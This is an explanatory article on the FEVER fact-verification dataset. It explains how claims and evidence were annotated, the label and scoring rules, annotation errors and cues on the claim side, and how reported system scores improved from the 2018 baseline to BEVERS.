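# The FEVER fact verification dataset: how claims and evidence are built, and whether high scores show that models read the evidence

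## The task, the three labels and the score

FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a dataset of 185,445 short English claims for testing whether a program can check a statement against a written source. The source is the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages as they stood in June 2017. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released the dataset in *FEVER*, when most datasets for this kind of checking held a few hundred claims. Researchers were still running new experiments on it in 2026.

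A system receives only a claim. It has to find the Wikipedia sentences that settle the claim and return them with one of three labels. SUPPORTED means the sentences give good reason to believe the claim, and REFUTED means they give good reason to disbelieve it. NOT ENOUGH INFO, or NEI, means Wikipedia does not settle the claim either way. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the words "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting, so each verdict is relative to Wikipedia.

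The most similar older task is natural language inference, in which a program gets a statement and a passage and decides whether the statement follows from the passage. In FEVER, the program must also find the evidence. This can be hard because a claim may not mention what would refute it. To refute "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", for example, the program needs a sentence that places Kauai in Hawaii, but the claim doesn't mention Hawaii.

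### What a record holds

Take a claim about the 1992 riots in Los Angeles, which needs one sentence from each of two pages:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In substance: the Rodney King riots happened in the US county with the most inhabitants |
| Label | SUPPORTED |
| Evidence, first sentence | From the page on the riots: they are also known as the Rodney King riots and occurred in Los Angeles County |
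| Evidence, second sentence | From the page on Los Angeles County: it is the country's most populous county |

Neither sentence is enough on its own, but together they form an evidence set, a group of sentences that is sufficient to support or refute the claim. Most claims need only one sentence. Thorne and colleagues report that 16.82% of claims need several, and that 12.15% have evidence from more than one page.

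The files give the location of each piece of evidence but not its text. Each evidence entry contains an annotation number, an internal number, a page name and a line number, in the order shown in sheffieldnlp's *FEVER Scorer*, the official scoring program. Only the page and line matter for scoring. For example, the record for the training claim that the actor Nikolaj Coster-Waldau worked with the Fox Broadcasting Company points to line 7 of his page. A program has to look up that line in a separate file of 5,416,537 Wikipedia pages.

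A claim can have several evidence sets, any one of which is enough. The annotators' guidelines illustrate this with the claim "George Washington was a soldier, born in 1732" and three sentences from his page. Sentence 1 introduces him as a politician and soldier, and the guidelines treat it as a complete set by itself. Sentence 2 reports his appointment as commander-in-chief and sentence 3 gives his date of birth, so those two make up another set. A system may return sentence 1, or sentences 2 and 3, but sentence 3 alone earns nothing. (As the guidelines print it, sentence 1 contains no birth year. Presumably it stands for a fuller Wikipedia sentence with the life dates in brackets.)

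NEI records have no evidence sets because the label means that the annotators found nothing in Wikipedia that would decide the claim. A model trained on FEVER still needs some text as input for these claims, so the researcher has to supply it from elsewhere.

The label also depends on how thoroughly the annotators searched. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) ran a public competition on the dataset, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*. Afterwards, volunteers and organisers checked sentences that the competing systems had returned for 618 claims. They found that Wikipedia supports 44 of the claims labelled NEI and refutes another 43. They also found 308 new evidence sets for claims that already had evidence. They prioritised claims on which many systems had failed, so these figures do not give an error rate for the whole dataset.

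### The splits, and what the files contain

Thorne and colleagues divided the claims by Wikipedia page, so that each page from which annotators drew claims feeds only one split:

| Split | Supported | Refuted | NEI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 | 145,449 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 9,999 |
| Reserved for the competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 | 19,998 |

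The training claims are 55% supported, 20% refuted and 25% NEI, while the other splits are balanced. A model that learns the training proportions is therefore biased towards SUPPORTED, which does not help its score on the test set.

The competition used different splits under the same names. Its development set has 6,666 claims per label, twice the number in the original paper, because it combines the paper's development and test sets. The row counts in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "fever"*, which describes a widely accessible copy of the data, show this. The paper's development file has 18,999 rows and its test file has 18,567, and the competition's labelled development file has 37,566, which is the sum of the two. The file sizes in bytes also add up exactly. The competition used the reserved 19,998 claims as its blind test, and the release leaves out their labels. CodaLab's *Fact Extraction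 and VERification (FEVER) Challenge* (2018), the page that scores submissions on the blind test, has run an evaluation with no end date since 28 July 2018.

A result "on the FEVER development set" can therefore refer to 9,999 claims or 19,998. The larger file includes the paper's entire test set, so a model tuned on that file has also been tuned on the test set.

Anyone who wants to compute scores from the Hugging Face copy also has to repair its line numbers first. Its loading script, Hugging Face's *FEVER dataset*, unpacks every evidence list into one row per sentence, which turns 145,449 training claims into 311,431 rows. The rows have no explicit number for the evidence set. The script gives NEI claims an empty page name and the line number −1, which is reasonable, but it also changes line number 0 to −1 because it treats zero as a missing value. Lines are numbered from zero, so all evidence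 from the opening sentence of a page loses its line number.

### Label accuracy and the FEVER score

Suppose a system has answered n claims. For claim number i, let aᵢ be 1 if the system's label matches the annotators' label, and 0 if it does not. Let eᵢ be 1 if the returned sentences contain at least one complete evidence set, or if the annotators' label is NEI, and 0 otherwise. Then:

Label accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

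FEVER score = (a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ) / n

The FEVER score is also called the "strict score". For a single claim, it is the product of two values that Chen and Li (2026) call answer correctness and evidence eligibility in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* The score cannot exceed label accuracy, and the gap between the two is the share of claims with the right label but no complete evidence set.

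The scoring program scores only the first five sentences a system returns and ignores the rest without penalty, so a system should put its best candidates first. Irrelevant sentences among the five don't lower the FEVER score, but they do lower a separate figure for evidence precision. In *scorer.py*, a public copy of the code, a separate branch handles the NEI exemption. If the annotators and the system both label a claim NEI, it counts as correct whatever sentences the system returned.

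Four invented submissions, for claims that appear in the paper and its guidelines, show the rules at work.

| Claim | Correct label | Invented submission | a | e | a × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Rodney King riots claim | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED, with only the sentence about the riots | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The George Washington claim | SUPPORTED | SUPPORTED, with sentences 2 and 3 and three irrelevant ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |
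| Shakira is Canadian. | NEI | NEI, with no sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Schindler's List received no awards. | REFUTED | SUPPORTED, with the sentence that lists its Academy Awards | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Label accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, and the FEVER score is 2/4, or 50%. The riots claim gets no credit in the FEVER score because only half of an evidence set was provided, and the *Schindler's List* claim gets none because its label is wrong, even though its evidence is perfect.

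Multiplying the column averages does not give the FEVER score. Both a and e average 0.75, so their product is 0.5625, but the score is 0.5. The difference of −0.0625 is the covariance of a and e, which is negative here because the labelling and retrieval errors occurred on different claims. A published label accuracy and evidence retrieval rate are therefore not enough to determine the FEVER score without knowing whether the system found the evidence for the same claims that it labelled correctly.

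A program that labels every claim NEI gets all 3,333 NEI claims in the paper's test set right and the other 6,666 claims wrong, so its label accuracy is 3,333/9,999, or 33.3%. Its FEVER score is also 33.3%, because NEI claims need no evidence. A program that labels every claim SUPPORTED and returns no sentences has the same label accuracy but a FEVER score of zero. A useful system should therefore have a FEVER score above 33.3%. The best pipeline in the original paper scored slightly less than that, at 31.87%.

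Actual models sometimes behave like the always-NEI program. As a control, Chen and Li asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge 64 FEVER claims with the evidence removed. It answered NEI every time, which was correct for 25 of the claims (39.1%). NEI was a sensible answer because the instructions had asked for answers grounded in evidence, and FEVER's rules would have given it full credit on those 25 claims. FEVEROUS, a later dataset that adds tables to the Wikipedia text, requires annotated evidence for NEI answers too, so the same answers with no evidence attached would get a strict score of zero there.

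Two papers can report different FEVER scores for identical output, because not every program that computes the score follows the official rules. Hugging Face's *FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) metric* has no five-sentence limit and no explicit exemption for NEI. It gives credit only if the returned sentences include a complete evidence set. If a user encodes an NEI claim with an empty list of sets, there is no set to match, so a correct NEI answer gets no credit. The score on the four submissions above would then drop from 50% to 25%, and the always-NEI program's score would drop from 33.3% to zero. If the user instead enters one set with no sentences in it, a correct NEI answer does get credit, because any submission contains the empty set.

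### Page retrieval, sentence selection and reading

Most systems in the 2018 competition divided the work into three stages, as the original baseline does. Its code, *naacl2018 fever*, runs them in this order:

1. Page retrieval compares the claim with the Wikipedia pages and keeps the five most similar.
2. Sentence selection ranks the sentences of those five pages by their similarity to the claim and keeps five.
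3. Reading joins the five sentences into one passage and passes it, with the claim, to a model that predicts the label. This model is the reader.

The baseline measures similarity with TF-IDF, which counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. A shared "Kauai" therefore counts for much more than a shared "largest".

Retrieval errors carry through to later stages. If page retrieval misses the page on Los Angeles County, no later stage can complete the evidence set for the riots claim, though the reader may still predict SUPPORTED without that evidence and add to label accuracy. To study reading by itself, researchers skip retrieval and give the reader the gold evidence, the sentences the annotators chose.

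Readers differ in what they are able to compute. The simplest is a linear reader, typically logistic regression on TF-IDF features. It learns one weight per word for each label, adds up the weighted word counts and picks the label with the highest total:

total for a label = constant + contributions of the claim's words + contributions of the evidence's words

If the model is linear and counts claim words and evidence words separately, a change in the evidence shifts each label's total by the same amount regardless of the claim. The word "Colombian" in the evidence pushes towards the same label whether the claim is that Shakira is Colombian or that she is Canadian. Such a model can respond to the evidence but cannot check it against the claim.

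A transformer reader can relate the words of the claim to those of the evidence. Transformers are neural networks that learn first from large amounts of ordinary text and then from the labelled claims. BERT is the best-known example. Their attention mechanism lets the representation of each word depend on every other word in the input, so the effect of "Colombian" in the evidence can vary with the nationality in the claim. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, uses a linear reader as a first screen that needs little computation, and four transformers as a stronger test. Large language models such as Qwen3-8B are also transformers, but they can label claims from written instructions without training on FEVER.

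### What "evidence-sensitive" can mean

The FEVER score requires a system to return the right evidence sentences, but it doesn't test whether the system used them to choose the label. The scorer checks evidence by comparing page names and line numbers, so a system that guessed every label from the wording of the claim would get full credit wherever the guess was right and the retrieval was complete. Chen and Li tested how much the score depends on retrieval by keeping Qwen3-8B's answers on 2,000 FEVER claims fixed and changing only the sentences submitted for scoring. When they replaced sentences ranked by word overlap with sentences ranked by a neural network, the FEVER score rose from 41.70% to 44.74% under the larger of their two limits on evidence length.

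Whether a model uses its evidence is therefore a separate question, which researchers usually study by changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same. They call a model "evidence-sensitive" when its answer changes, but they have changed the evidence in quite different ways. The riots claim can illustrate these differences.

If both evidence sentences are replaced with sentences about another topic, such as Shakira, a model that uses its evidence at all should stop answering SUPPORTED. Evidence shuffling does this to a whole dataset by giving each claim the evidence of another claim while keeping the claim's label. Shao computes ΔEvi, the accuracy with the proper evidence minus the accuracy with shuffled evidence. A value near zero means that accuracy did not depend on which claim's evidence the model saw. A model could get a clearly positive value just by noticing that no name in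 the claim appears in the shuffled evidence, so Shao presents the method as a test of sensitivity to the identity of the evidence, not of the quality of reasoning.

Changing a fact in the evidence while keeping the same topic can change the correct label. If the sentence about the riots stays the same but the other one now ranks Los Angeles County second in population, the correct label becomes REFUTED. The names and nearly all the words are unchanged, so matching names no longer helps. A model that uses only the claim gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets at most one right. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) keeps FEVER claims fixed in this way while swapping the evidence, and counts how often the answer follows the new evidence and how often it stays with the original label.

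If we delete the sentence about the county's population, the remaining sentence is on topic and doesn't contradict the claim, but it isn't enough to settle it. A model that relies on the text should notice that information is missing and switch to NEI. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) distinguishes insufficient evidence from absent evidence, which a model can recognise from an empty or placeholder text without comparing it with the claim. The study replaces proper evidence with insufficient evidence and measures how far the model's confidence in the original label falls.

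*Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026), a study of shortening documents before anyone knows which questions will follow, suggests that losing evidence changes a model's answers only part of the time. It cut 200 FEVER documents to 25% of their length and looked at claims that a language model had judged correctly from the full text. The judgement flipped for 45% of claims when the cut document had lost some of the claim's annotated evidence, compared with 1% when the evidence survived. In the 55% of cases where the judgement stood despite the loss, the model may have already known the facts or guessed from the claim. Some of these documents may also still have contained enough evidence, because the study pools all of a claim's evidence sets into one and so might count evidence as lost even when one of the alternative sets was complete.

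## How annotators wrote the claims and chose the evidence

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER in two stages. Annotators first wrote claims based on single sentences from Wikipedia. In a separate task, annotators labelled each claim and picked out the evidence without being told which sentence the claim came from. Fifty native speakers of US English worked on the dataset, and 25 of them only wrote claims.

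### Writing claims from sampled sentences

Annotators wrote claims from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. These were 5,000 pages from a list of the most visited, plus the pages they link to. An annotator received a random sentence and wrote several claims about the subject of its page. Each claim had to contain a single piece of information and refer to its subject by name, without pronouns or hedges such as "might be". Under the guidelines, annotators did not need to worry about whether the source sentence was accurate.

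A claim written from the source sentence alone would be little more than a paraphrase, and a program could check it by matching words. But if annotators drew freely on what they knew, Wikipedia might contain nothing to check the claim against. As a compromise, annotators also received a "dictionary" containing the opening sentence of every page that the source sentence links to.

One example in the guidelines starts from a sentence that lists the countries bordering India. The dictionary entry for China describes it as the world's most populous country, so the annotator can write that India has a land border with the world's most populous country. A system then needs sentences from two pages to check the claim. The dictionary probably accounts for many of the claims with evidence from more than one page.

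### The six mutations

The annotators then altered their claims in up to six ways, called mutations in the paper. They had about a minute for each and could leave a box blank if they couldn't think of anything sensible. They were free to use their own knowledge and to make things up. The guidelines illustrate all six mutations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". The last column below shows what follows for the altered claim if Wikipedia supports the original.

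| Mutation | Altered claim | Label that follows from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | SUPPORTED |
| Negation | Obama has never been to the UK before. | REFUTED |
| Substitution by something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | None: it depends on what Wikipedia has about France |
| Substitution by something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | None: a separate fact |
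| More specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | None: a tour of the UK could leave out London |
| More general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | SUPPORTED, given that the UK was in the EU in 2017 |

Mutated claims can therefore still be true. Paraphrases and generalisations should stay supported, negations should be refuted, and the other three types can end up with any label. All the original and mutated claims went on to the labelling stage. They averaged 9.4 tokens (roughly, words).

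Thorne and Vlachos (2021), in *Evidence-based Factual Error Correction*, later released the unaltered facts behind some of the claims, so that researchers could train programs to undo the changes. The release covers 79,970 training claims, a little over half of FEVER's training set. Of these, 37,961 are supported, 20,075 are refuted and 21,934 are NEI. The counts are not broken down by type of mutation, so they don't show how often a substitution, for example, was labelled REFUTED and how often NEI.

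### Labelling a claim from selected sentences

The labelling screen showed the introduction of the page the claim was about and the introductions of the pages linked from it. Annotators could also add any other Wikipedia page by pasting in its address. They would need to do this for "Colin Firth is a Gemini", for example. Firth's page gives his birthday as 10 September, and the Gemini page gives the sign's dates as 21 May to 21 June, so the two pages together refute the claim. Annotators were advised to spend no more than two or three minutes on each claim.

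Annotators had to choose a label by asking whether the selected sentences alone gave them stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. If they weren't sure, they had to add a further sentence that would settle the matter. They could use common sense, but not their own knowledge of the subject.

One hard case in the FEVER paper is the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Her page calls her a Colombian singer, which many readers would take as a refutation. Thorne and colleagues recommended NEI, because a Colombian singer could also hold Canadian citizenship. They wanted more explicit evidence before calling the claim refuted, such as a sentence saying that she was denied Canadian citizenship.

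Because the label depends only on the selected sentences, it can differ from the truth. A false claim can be labeled NEI because no sentence contradicts it explicitly enough, or SUPPORTED because Wikipedia contains an error. Wikipedia pages can also contradict each other. Thorne and colleagues found that one page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd, so a claim that gives either rank has evidence both for and against it.

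Anyone can check a SUPPORTED or REFUTED label by reading the selected sentences. An NEI label is harder to verify because a single overlooked sentence is enough to make it wrong, and annotators could not search all of Wikipedia in three minutes. Annotators who reached the end of the page without finding evidence pressed a "Skip" button and gave "Not enough information" as the reason.

Annotators did not always apply the caution of the Shakira example. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) reproduces the FEVER claim that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books. The claim is labelled REFUTED on the evidence of a sentence saying that she appears in American comic books. A character can appear in both, so by the reasoning about citizenship this claim should be NEI. Even the guidelines are inconsistent, since they treat "Water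 occurs artificially" as refuted by a sentence saying that water also occurs in nature, which leaves open whether it occurs artificially too. A model trained on these labels has to learn when annotators treated a difference as a contradiction, and the evidence alone doesn't always determine that.

As the work went on, the annotators added rules for common cases:

- A list of someone's films or jobs may be incomplete, so a page that calls a person an actor doesn't refute the claim that they are a lawyer.
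- The claim that a person was in a film can only be refuted if the person was born after its release, or if their acting debut came years later.
- Someone who won five Academy Awards also won three.
- Annotators should flag claims with vague words such as "many" or "famous", and anything about deaths, recent large disasters or controversial religious and social questions.

The last rule excludes much of what professional fact-checkers deal with. Thorne and Vlachos describe the data as synthetic and biased towards popular entities, and warn that it may not represent the errors found in real documents.

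The annotators also had context that a system may lack. They knew which page a claim was about, so they could easily tell that "United" in "David Beckham was with United" meant Manchester United and not United Airlines. They could also use a page's title to work out whom a pronoun referred to, but the interface did not record when they did this. For example, one evidence sentence in the guidelines, for a claim about Samuel L. Jackson, begins "He is a highly prolific actor", which doesn't identify him without the page title.

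### Agreement and accuracy

The labelling stage also served as a check on the writing. Annotators skipped 1.01% of claims, found typos in 2.11%, and flagged 6.63% as too vague or ambiguous, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered." The authors excluded the vague ones. They then checked the labels and evidence in three ways:

| Check | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five annotators label the same claim | 7,506 claims | Fleiss κ = 0.6841 |
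| Expert annotators search all of Wikipedia for evidence, with no suggested time limit | 1% of the data | Precision 95.42%, recall 72.36% |
| The authors check labels and evidence themselves | 227 examples | 91.2% annotated correctly |

Fleiss κ (kappa) measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of annotator pairs who give a claim the same label, and Pₑ is the share expected if they picked labels at random with the same overall frequencies. About 50% of FEVER claims are supported, 23% are refuted and 26% are NEI. If the sample had similar proportions, Pₑ would be about 0.38, and a κ of 0.6841 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 80% of claims.

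FEVER's agreement is close to the 0.7 that Thorne and colleagues cite for an earlier inference dataset, whose annotators were given the text and didn't have to search for it. The search seems to cause much of the disagreement. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that adds tables, reports slightly lower agreement than FEVER overall, but 0.92 on claims for which the annotators had chosen identical evidence. *CFEVER* (2024), a Chinese counterpart, reports a higher κ of 0.7934 among five annotators on 1,936 claims. But a separate review of 700 of its claims found that 84.4% had correct labels and evidence, less than FEVER's 91.2%, so higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

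In a sample of 227 FEVER examples, most of the faulty ones had the right label but insufficient evidence. Only four of the 227 (1.8%) had the wrong label. With a sample of this size, the true rate of wrong labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 4.4%.

Even 4.4% looks too low given the agreement figure. If a claim has a single correct label and two annotators disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong. So if pairs disagree on 20% of claims, the average annotator is wrong on at least 10%. Some claims, like the one about Shakira, may be borderline, so that an author would accept either label. The authors may also have missed the same evidence as the annotators, since confirming an NEI label would require a new search of Wikipedia. The 1.8% is therefore better evidence about the SUPPORTED and REFUTED labels than about NEI.

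### Missing evidence and its effect on scores

Nearly all the sentences that ordinary annotators chose were also in the experts' selection (95.42% precision). The evidence is incomplete, however, because the ordinary annotators missed more than a quarter of the sentences that the experts found (72.36% recall).

Many of the missed sentences are redundant. For "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert added 34 sentences, most of them about individual films he appeared in. The guidelines didn't require this much from ordinary annotators. If several dictionary entries were equally relevant, as in a list of films, annotators were to tick only the first.

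Redundant sentences still matter for scoring. If a system labels the Akshay Kumar claim SUPPORTED and returns a sentence about his role in the comedy *Hera Pheri* that is missing from the annotations, it gets credit for the label but none in the FEVER score, even though the sentence supports the claim. The scoring program treats valid evidence that the annotators missed the same as an irrelevant sentence.

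Thorne and colleagues examined how often this happened to their baseline. They took 961 test predictions with a wrong label or wrong evidence and went through them by hand:

| Finding | Number | Share of 961 |
|---|---|---|
| The system found no correct evidence | 560 | 58.27% |
| The label was right but the evidence did not meet the requirements | 274 | 28.51% |
| The system found valid evidence that the annotators had missed | 210 | 21.85% |
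| The system found suitable evidence but chose the wrong label | 133 | 13.84% |
| The annotators' label was wrong | 13 | 1.35% |
| New evidence contradicted the annotators' evidence | 5 | 0.52% |

The categories overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The baseline failed on 68.13% of the test claims by the FEVER score. If the sample is representative, the baseline found valid but unlisted evidence for 21.85% of those failures, or about 15% of all test claims. Full credit for that evidence could have raised its score by at most 15 percentage points. The gain would have been smaller, because some of these claims also had the wrong label and some of the new evidence may have been incomplete.

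The authors expected to miss evidence and proposed that people judge the unlisted sentences that systems return. Volunteers and organisers began doing this after the 2018 competition and found the 308 new evidence sets mentioned earlier, of which 280 were single sentences. When Thorne and colleagues published their report on the competition, the volunteers had covered 618 of the 18,846 claims that at least one system had failed on. Results on the blind test therefore still depended largely on the original annotators' searches.

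### How reliable the NEI labels are

In that check, volunteers and organisers corrected 87 NEI labels but only three SUPPORTED or REFUTED labels. Although the sample was not representative, this imbalance is what one would expect if annotators rarely misread the evidence in front of them but often missed evidence elsewhere.

A November 2026 experiment suggests the same thing, but less clearly. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter language model the same 100 FEVER claims under two conditions. In one, it could search only 46 passages, all of which the annotators had selected as evidence for claims in the sample. In the other, it could search all of FEVER's Wikipedia.

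| Annotators' label | Agreement when searching 46 passages | Agreement when searching all of Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTED or REFUTED | 57 of 66 | 56 of 66 |
| NEI | 24 of 34 | 6 of 34 |

The 24 correct NEI answers are less impressive because the small collection often held nothing on the subject of an NEI claim. The 6 are more interesting because, with the relevant pages available, the model nearly always decided that Wikipedia supported or refuted the claim. It agreed with the annotators on only 13 of 72 further NEI claims from FEVER's development set.

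The model may have found evidence that the annotators had missed, or it may have relied on evidence they would have considered too weak, for instance by treating "Colombian" as a refutation of "Canadian". Finding out which would require reading the passages behind the model's answers, and Pavlíček and colleagues did not check. In five other cases across FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0, the model had complete evidence for a refuted claim but answered NEI because no sentence stated the contradiction outright. For example, it did not treat the description of a film as science fiction as refuting the claim that it was a horror film. These cases make it less obvious that the model was relying on weak evidence, but there are few of them. Many of the 100 claims are also variants of one another, and together they form only 43 groups, so the 34 NEI claims provide less independent evidence than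 34 unrelated claims would.

Santra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-to-Correct+*, give examples of errors but no error rate. In the version of FEVER they used, which was adapted for correcting claims, "Phoenix, Arizona is a U.S. state" and "Great white sharks have never killed people" are clearly false but appeared as true statements. The researchers also count "Exit the King is by a man" as an annotation error because the correct answer would name the playwright, Eugène Ionesco. FEVER's rules allow that claim, because writers were supposed to produce more general versions of facts. Counting such claims would overstate the number of errors.

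### Design choices that could leave traces in the wording

The annotators who labelled the claims did not see the source sentences, but the writers knew how they were changing each claim. A writer asked for a negation knew that the result should contradict the original. If writers tend to use certain words for negations, those words will predict REFUTED. A word or phrase that predicts the label regardless of the evidence is a claim-side cue, and a model can learn it without reading any evidence.

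During trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators had trouble negating a claim in any way other than adding "not". They added more examples and redesigned the interface to show all six mutations at once and highlight any that contained "not". They also drew a diagram of related entities and categories to help annotators with substitutions.

The redesign discouraged writers from using "not", but they still had to express negation somehow. The guidelines' example uses "never", and another example of a refuted claim is that *Schindler's List* received "no awards". Pavlíček and colleagues discuss a refuted claim that Labor Day is "incapable of" honouring workers' contributions. Such wording may be less common than "not", but it could reveal the label just as well. Schulte, Binau and Derczynski (2020), in *Maintaining Quality in FEVER Annotation*, point out that human writers can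 leave superficial patterns involuntarily, for example because they are tired. FEVER's writers had a minute per claim and six boxes to fill, so they had reason to reuse phrases that had worked before.

Other mutations could leave cues too. Making a claim more general tends to produce phrases such as "a man" or "a country", and the new claim should usually be supported. Making a claim more specific adds details that Wikipedia may not mention, which makes the NEI label more likely.

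The labelling rules can also create cues, however varied the writing is. Because it is so hard to refute the claim that someone was in a film, a false claim of this form will usually be labelled NEI. The same goes for claims about a second job or nationality. A model could learn that a claim with "was in" followed by a film title is seldom REFUTED. That would be correct under FEVER's rules, but the model could learn it without reading any evidence about the film.

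In their error analysis, Thorne and colleagues found 11 claims that needed no evidence because they were true by definition or contradicted themselves.

The choice of popular pages gives models another way to label claims without reading the evidence, which matters more for language models than for the systems of 2018. A model trained on large amounts of web text has probably seen the main facts about well-known people and films many times. It may label a claim about Barack Obama correctly from memory, even if the wording contains no clue to the label.

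## What systems score, and whether errors come from retrieval or from reading

The best system in the original 2018 FEVER paper had a FEVER score of 31.87%. Five years later, a pipeline with the same three stages reached 77.70%. The 2018 system usually failed because it had not found the evidence. The later one found it for most claims, and most of its remaining errors were wrong labels.

### The 2018 baseline

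Thorne and colleagues tested each stage of their baseline separately on the development set. Of the claims that need evidence, 55.30% had a complete evidence set in the top five pages. After sentence selection cut those pages to five sentences, only 44.22% still had one.

These percentages limit the FEVER score. One third of the claims are NEI and need no evidence. If r is the share of the other claims for which a system returns a complete evidence set, then even a perfect reader is limited to:

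highest possible FEVER score = 1/3 + 2/3 × r

The five retrieved pages contain complete evidence for 44.22% of the claims that need it (r = 0.4422), which limits the score to 62.8%. Retrieving 100 pages would have raised that share to 86.59%, but sentence selection would then have had to find the evidence in far more text.

The reader was a decomposable attention model, a neural network from before transformers that matches words in the claim with words in the evidence. It chose the right label for 80.82% of development claims when given gold evidence (or, for NEI claims, a sentence from the most similar page). With retrieved sentences, its label accuracy was 52.09%, so imperfect retrieval lowered accuracy by about 29 points.

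When Thorne and colleagues skipped sentence selection and gave the model all five pages, label accuracy fell to 41.57%, even though the full pages contained complete evidence for more claims than the five selected sentences did.

The whole pipeline had a label accuracy of 50.91% and a FEVER score of 31.87% on the test set. The manual error analysis described earlier also suggests that retrieval caused more errors than reading. The pipeline failed to find correct evidence about four times as often as it chose the wrong label despite having suitable evidence.

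### From the 2018 competition to BEVERS

Twenty-three teams entered the competition in July 2018, and 19 of them beat the baseline, which scored only 27.45% on the blind test. Later systems usually report blind-test results too, so this is the baseline figure to compare them with. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which is label accuracy minus FEVER score in percentage points. Evidence recall is the share of supported and refuted claims for which the system returned a complete evidence set.

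| System | Year | Evidence recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2018 | 47.87 | 48.84 | 27.45 | 21.39 |
| Athene | 2018 | 85.19 | 65.46 | 61.58 | 3.88 |
| UCL Machine Reading Group | 2018 | 82.84 | 67.62 | 62.52 | 5.10 |
| UNC-NLP | 2018 | 70.91 | 68.21 | 64.21 | 4.00 |
| KGAT | 2019 | 87.47 | 74.07 | 70.38 | 3.69 |
| LisT5 | 2021 | – | 79.35 | 75.87 | 3.48 |
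| Stammbach's system | 2021 | – | 79.20 | 76.80 | 2.40 |
| ProoFVer | 2022 | – | 79.47 | 76.82 | 2.65 |
| BEVERS | 2023 | – | 80.24 | 77.70 | 2.54 |

According to Thorne and colleagues, many teams in the competition improved page retrieval by searching for pages that matched names and noun phrases in the claim. The winner, UNC-NLP, also ranked pages by how often people viewed them. Ranking by views works on FEVER because its claims come from popular pages, but it might not work on other claims.

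Athene retrieved the best evidence, but UNC-NLP labelled more claims correctly and won. By the formula above, Athene's retrieval allowed a score of up to 90.1% and UNC-NLP's only 80.6%, so reading had already become an important source of errors.

The next improvements came from transformers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Fact Verification with Kernel Graph Attention Network*, introduced KGAT, which is designed to combine several sentences. The claim "Al Jardine is an American rhythm guitarist", for example, needs one sentence that calls him an American musician and another that says he was his band's rhythm guitarist. KGAT pairs the claim with each retrieved sentence, encodes each pair with a transformer and passes information between the pairs. It then predicts a label from each pair and takes a weighted average:

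P(label) = w₁P₁(label) + w₂P₂(label) + … + w₅P₅(label)

Here Pᵢ is the prediction from sentence i, given what the other sentences contributed, and wᵢ is the weight the model assigns to that sentence. The weights add up to 1.

KGAT scored 70.38% on the blind test but 76.11% on the development set. Liu and colleagues included gold evidence in their development inputs, which may explain some of the difference and makes the blind-test score safer to quote.

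DeHaven and Scott (2023), in *BEVERS*, kept the standard pipeline and carefully tuned each part:

1. Page retrieval searches titles and page texts separately with TF-IDF. It also compares names in the claim with page titles, allowing for small spelling differences.
2. Sentence selection scores each sentence with a transformer, then follows the links in the best sentences to further pages. The score of a sentence found this way is multiplied by the score of the sentence that led to it, so that it rarely displaces better evidence.
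3. The reader makes one prediction from each of the five sentences and one from all five together. A small classifier combines the six predictions into a label.

Following links raised evidence recall on the development set from 92.03% to 94.41%. Combining sentences in the reader mattered less, since a version that read all the sentences together scored 76.69%, compared with 76.09% for one that read each separately and then merged the predictions. Most FEVER claims need only one sentence of evidence, so the FEVER score depends little on the ability to combine several.

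DeHaven and Scott also ran their reader on the evidence that KGAT had retrieved, so the 7.32-point improvement from KGAT to BEVERS can be divided between reading and retrieval. The new reader alone, built on a transformer of similar size, raised the score from 70.38% to 74.08%. Replacing KGAT's evidence with their own raised it to 76.89%, and a larger transformer raised it to 77.70%. Reading therefore accounts for at least 4.51 points and the change of evidence for 2.81, though some of those 2.81 points may come from the reader labeling claims more accurately when given better text.

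DeHaven and Scott described BEVERS's result as the highest of any system at the time, published or unpublished. BEVERS still failed on 22.3% of the blind-test claims, and missing evidence can explain only a small part of this. If its recall was as high as on the development set, it lacked complete evidence for about 3.7% of all claims. With KGAT's lower test recall of 87.47%, the figure would be 8.4%.

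Some of the other failures may come from uncertain labels rather than reading errors. Two annotators agree on about 80% of claims, by the estimate in the previous section, and BEVERS agrees with the official labels at about the same rate (80.24%). The comparison is rough because the blind test has a higher share of refuted and NEI claims than the dataset as a whole. Still, it suggests that to score much higher, a system would have to learn the annotators' habits as well as read accurately.

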